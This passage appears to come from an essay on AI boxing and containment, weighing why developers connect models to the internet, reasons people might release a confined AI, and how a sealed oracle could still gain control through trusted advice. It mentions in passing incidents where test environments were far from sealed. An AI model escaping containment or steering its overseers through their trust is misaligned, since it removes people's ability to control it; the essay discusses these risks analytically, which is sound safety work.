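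Even mathematics may depend on human knowledge. If Tao's first impression is right, the Riemann proof relies on theories that people took decades to develop, and an AI that started with only axioms would have to reinvent them. Its makers could instead supply a formal library such as Mathlib, which contains far less about people than the internet does. Claude learned from much more than that, so we can't tell from its success whether a system trained only on formal mathematics could have found the proof.

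One forum commenter suggested that a boxed AI could make products that need little human knowledge, such as strategy games or detailed virtual worlds full of plants and animals. Its owners could check these for danger before selling them. The commenter admitted that this would be less profitable than a system with internet access. Another commenter asked how an AI that had never heard of people could make anything relevant to them.

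### Would anyone use the box?

The researcher Beren Millidge gave up on boxing in 2023, although he still thought it could work. He believed that several independent layers of security would give people a good chance of containing an advanced AI, since even a superintelligence doesn't know everything and would find it hard to defeat safeguards it had never seen. But Microsoft had connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through its Bing search engine, and free software made it easy for anyone to give a language model tools and web access. These developments convinced him that people would not box AI well, and probably wouldn't try. He expected developers to connect advanced systems to the internet at once, probably even during training.

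Events since then mostly support this. As of late 2026, AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and act through their users' accounts are ordinary commercial products. The incidents involving Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5 also showed that some test environments have been far from sealed.

Companies do keep some models from the public. Tao describes the model behind the Riemann proof as an internal one. But keeping a model internal restricts who can use it more than what it can do, and Alpöge evidently got much more from this one than a system restricted to a fixed computation would give. Developers might be more careful with a system they believed to be superintelligent, but they would then be giving up the freedom that had made its predecessors useful.

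The economic argument is older than these products. In 2016 gwern argued that even if people could build a safe AI that only answered questions, they would make more money from one that acted, because it could do more things and do them better and faster. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) makes a similar case about companies that put AI in charge of their business. A large, established company might hesitate because a malfunction could ruin it, which gives an opening to a start-up with less to lose. Financial firms already trusted algorithms with enormous sums, even though a software fault had cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

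*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons besides money that people might release a confined AI. Some may think it wrong to confine an AI, or come to see it as something like their child. A team may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its AI is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI because even a small chance of rescue seems better than none. Others may have criminal or terrorist motives.

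Byrnes once argued against the economic objection on the grounds that, whatever safe design people choose, someone will be able to gain an advantage with a less restricted one. Society therefore has to agree on a limit at some point and enforce it, and he thought oracles were a good place to set it. "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a simple rule, and outside inspectors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A rule about how much influence an agent may have on the world would be much vaguer. He also expected that a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a free agent than to remove the restraints from an AI that already acts in the world.

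Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The post's point about simple rules still seems sound, and a rule that allowed only a lamp would be even simpler. But such an agreement is harder to reach now than before, because companies that sell agents would have to withdraw products that people use.

Critics of boxing may have contributed to the neglect of it. One forum commenter says, roughly, that optimists proposed putting dangerous AI in a box, Eliezer Yudkowsky persuaded them that it wouldn't work, and so they stopped bothering with boxes. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI would have waited longer to connect its models to the internet if safety researchers had campaigned for boxing as an imperfect precaution. Nobody can know, but a box that would fail against a superintelligence might still limit the damage from a weaker system.

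### Why perfect containment would not be enough

Sotala points out that even if a cautious team keeps its AI perfectly contained forever, this does little good if another group later builds an AI and deliberately sets it free.

The contained AI could also end up in charge. People who have followed its advice successfully for years may lack the time or confidence to question it, and an official who follows its recommendations is hard to blame when something goes wrong. Sotala gives the example of military robots that point out the likely positions of enemy snipers. Soldiers who trust such a robot completely are in effect carrying out its orders, so giving the robot a gun would change little. This danger is smaller for the sealed machine, which offers no advice and never chooses the subject. It grows if people use the machine for a long series of designs and build every one that gets a yes.

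In an online discussion, one commenter argued that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew that containment was not enough. The commenter wrote that if several organisations had an oracle for a significant length of time, the result would be "a world-ending failure", and that the real question was whether somebody who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. Sotala replied that the main papers, including Chalmers (2010) and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), didn't mention this and discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that it would be sufficient.

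According to the commenter, researchers saw no good outcome unless one careful project gained a decisive lead, but they avoided saying so in public because it sounded too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".
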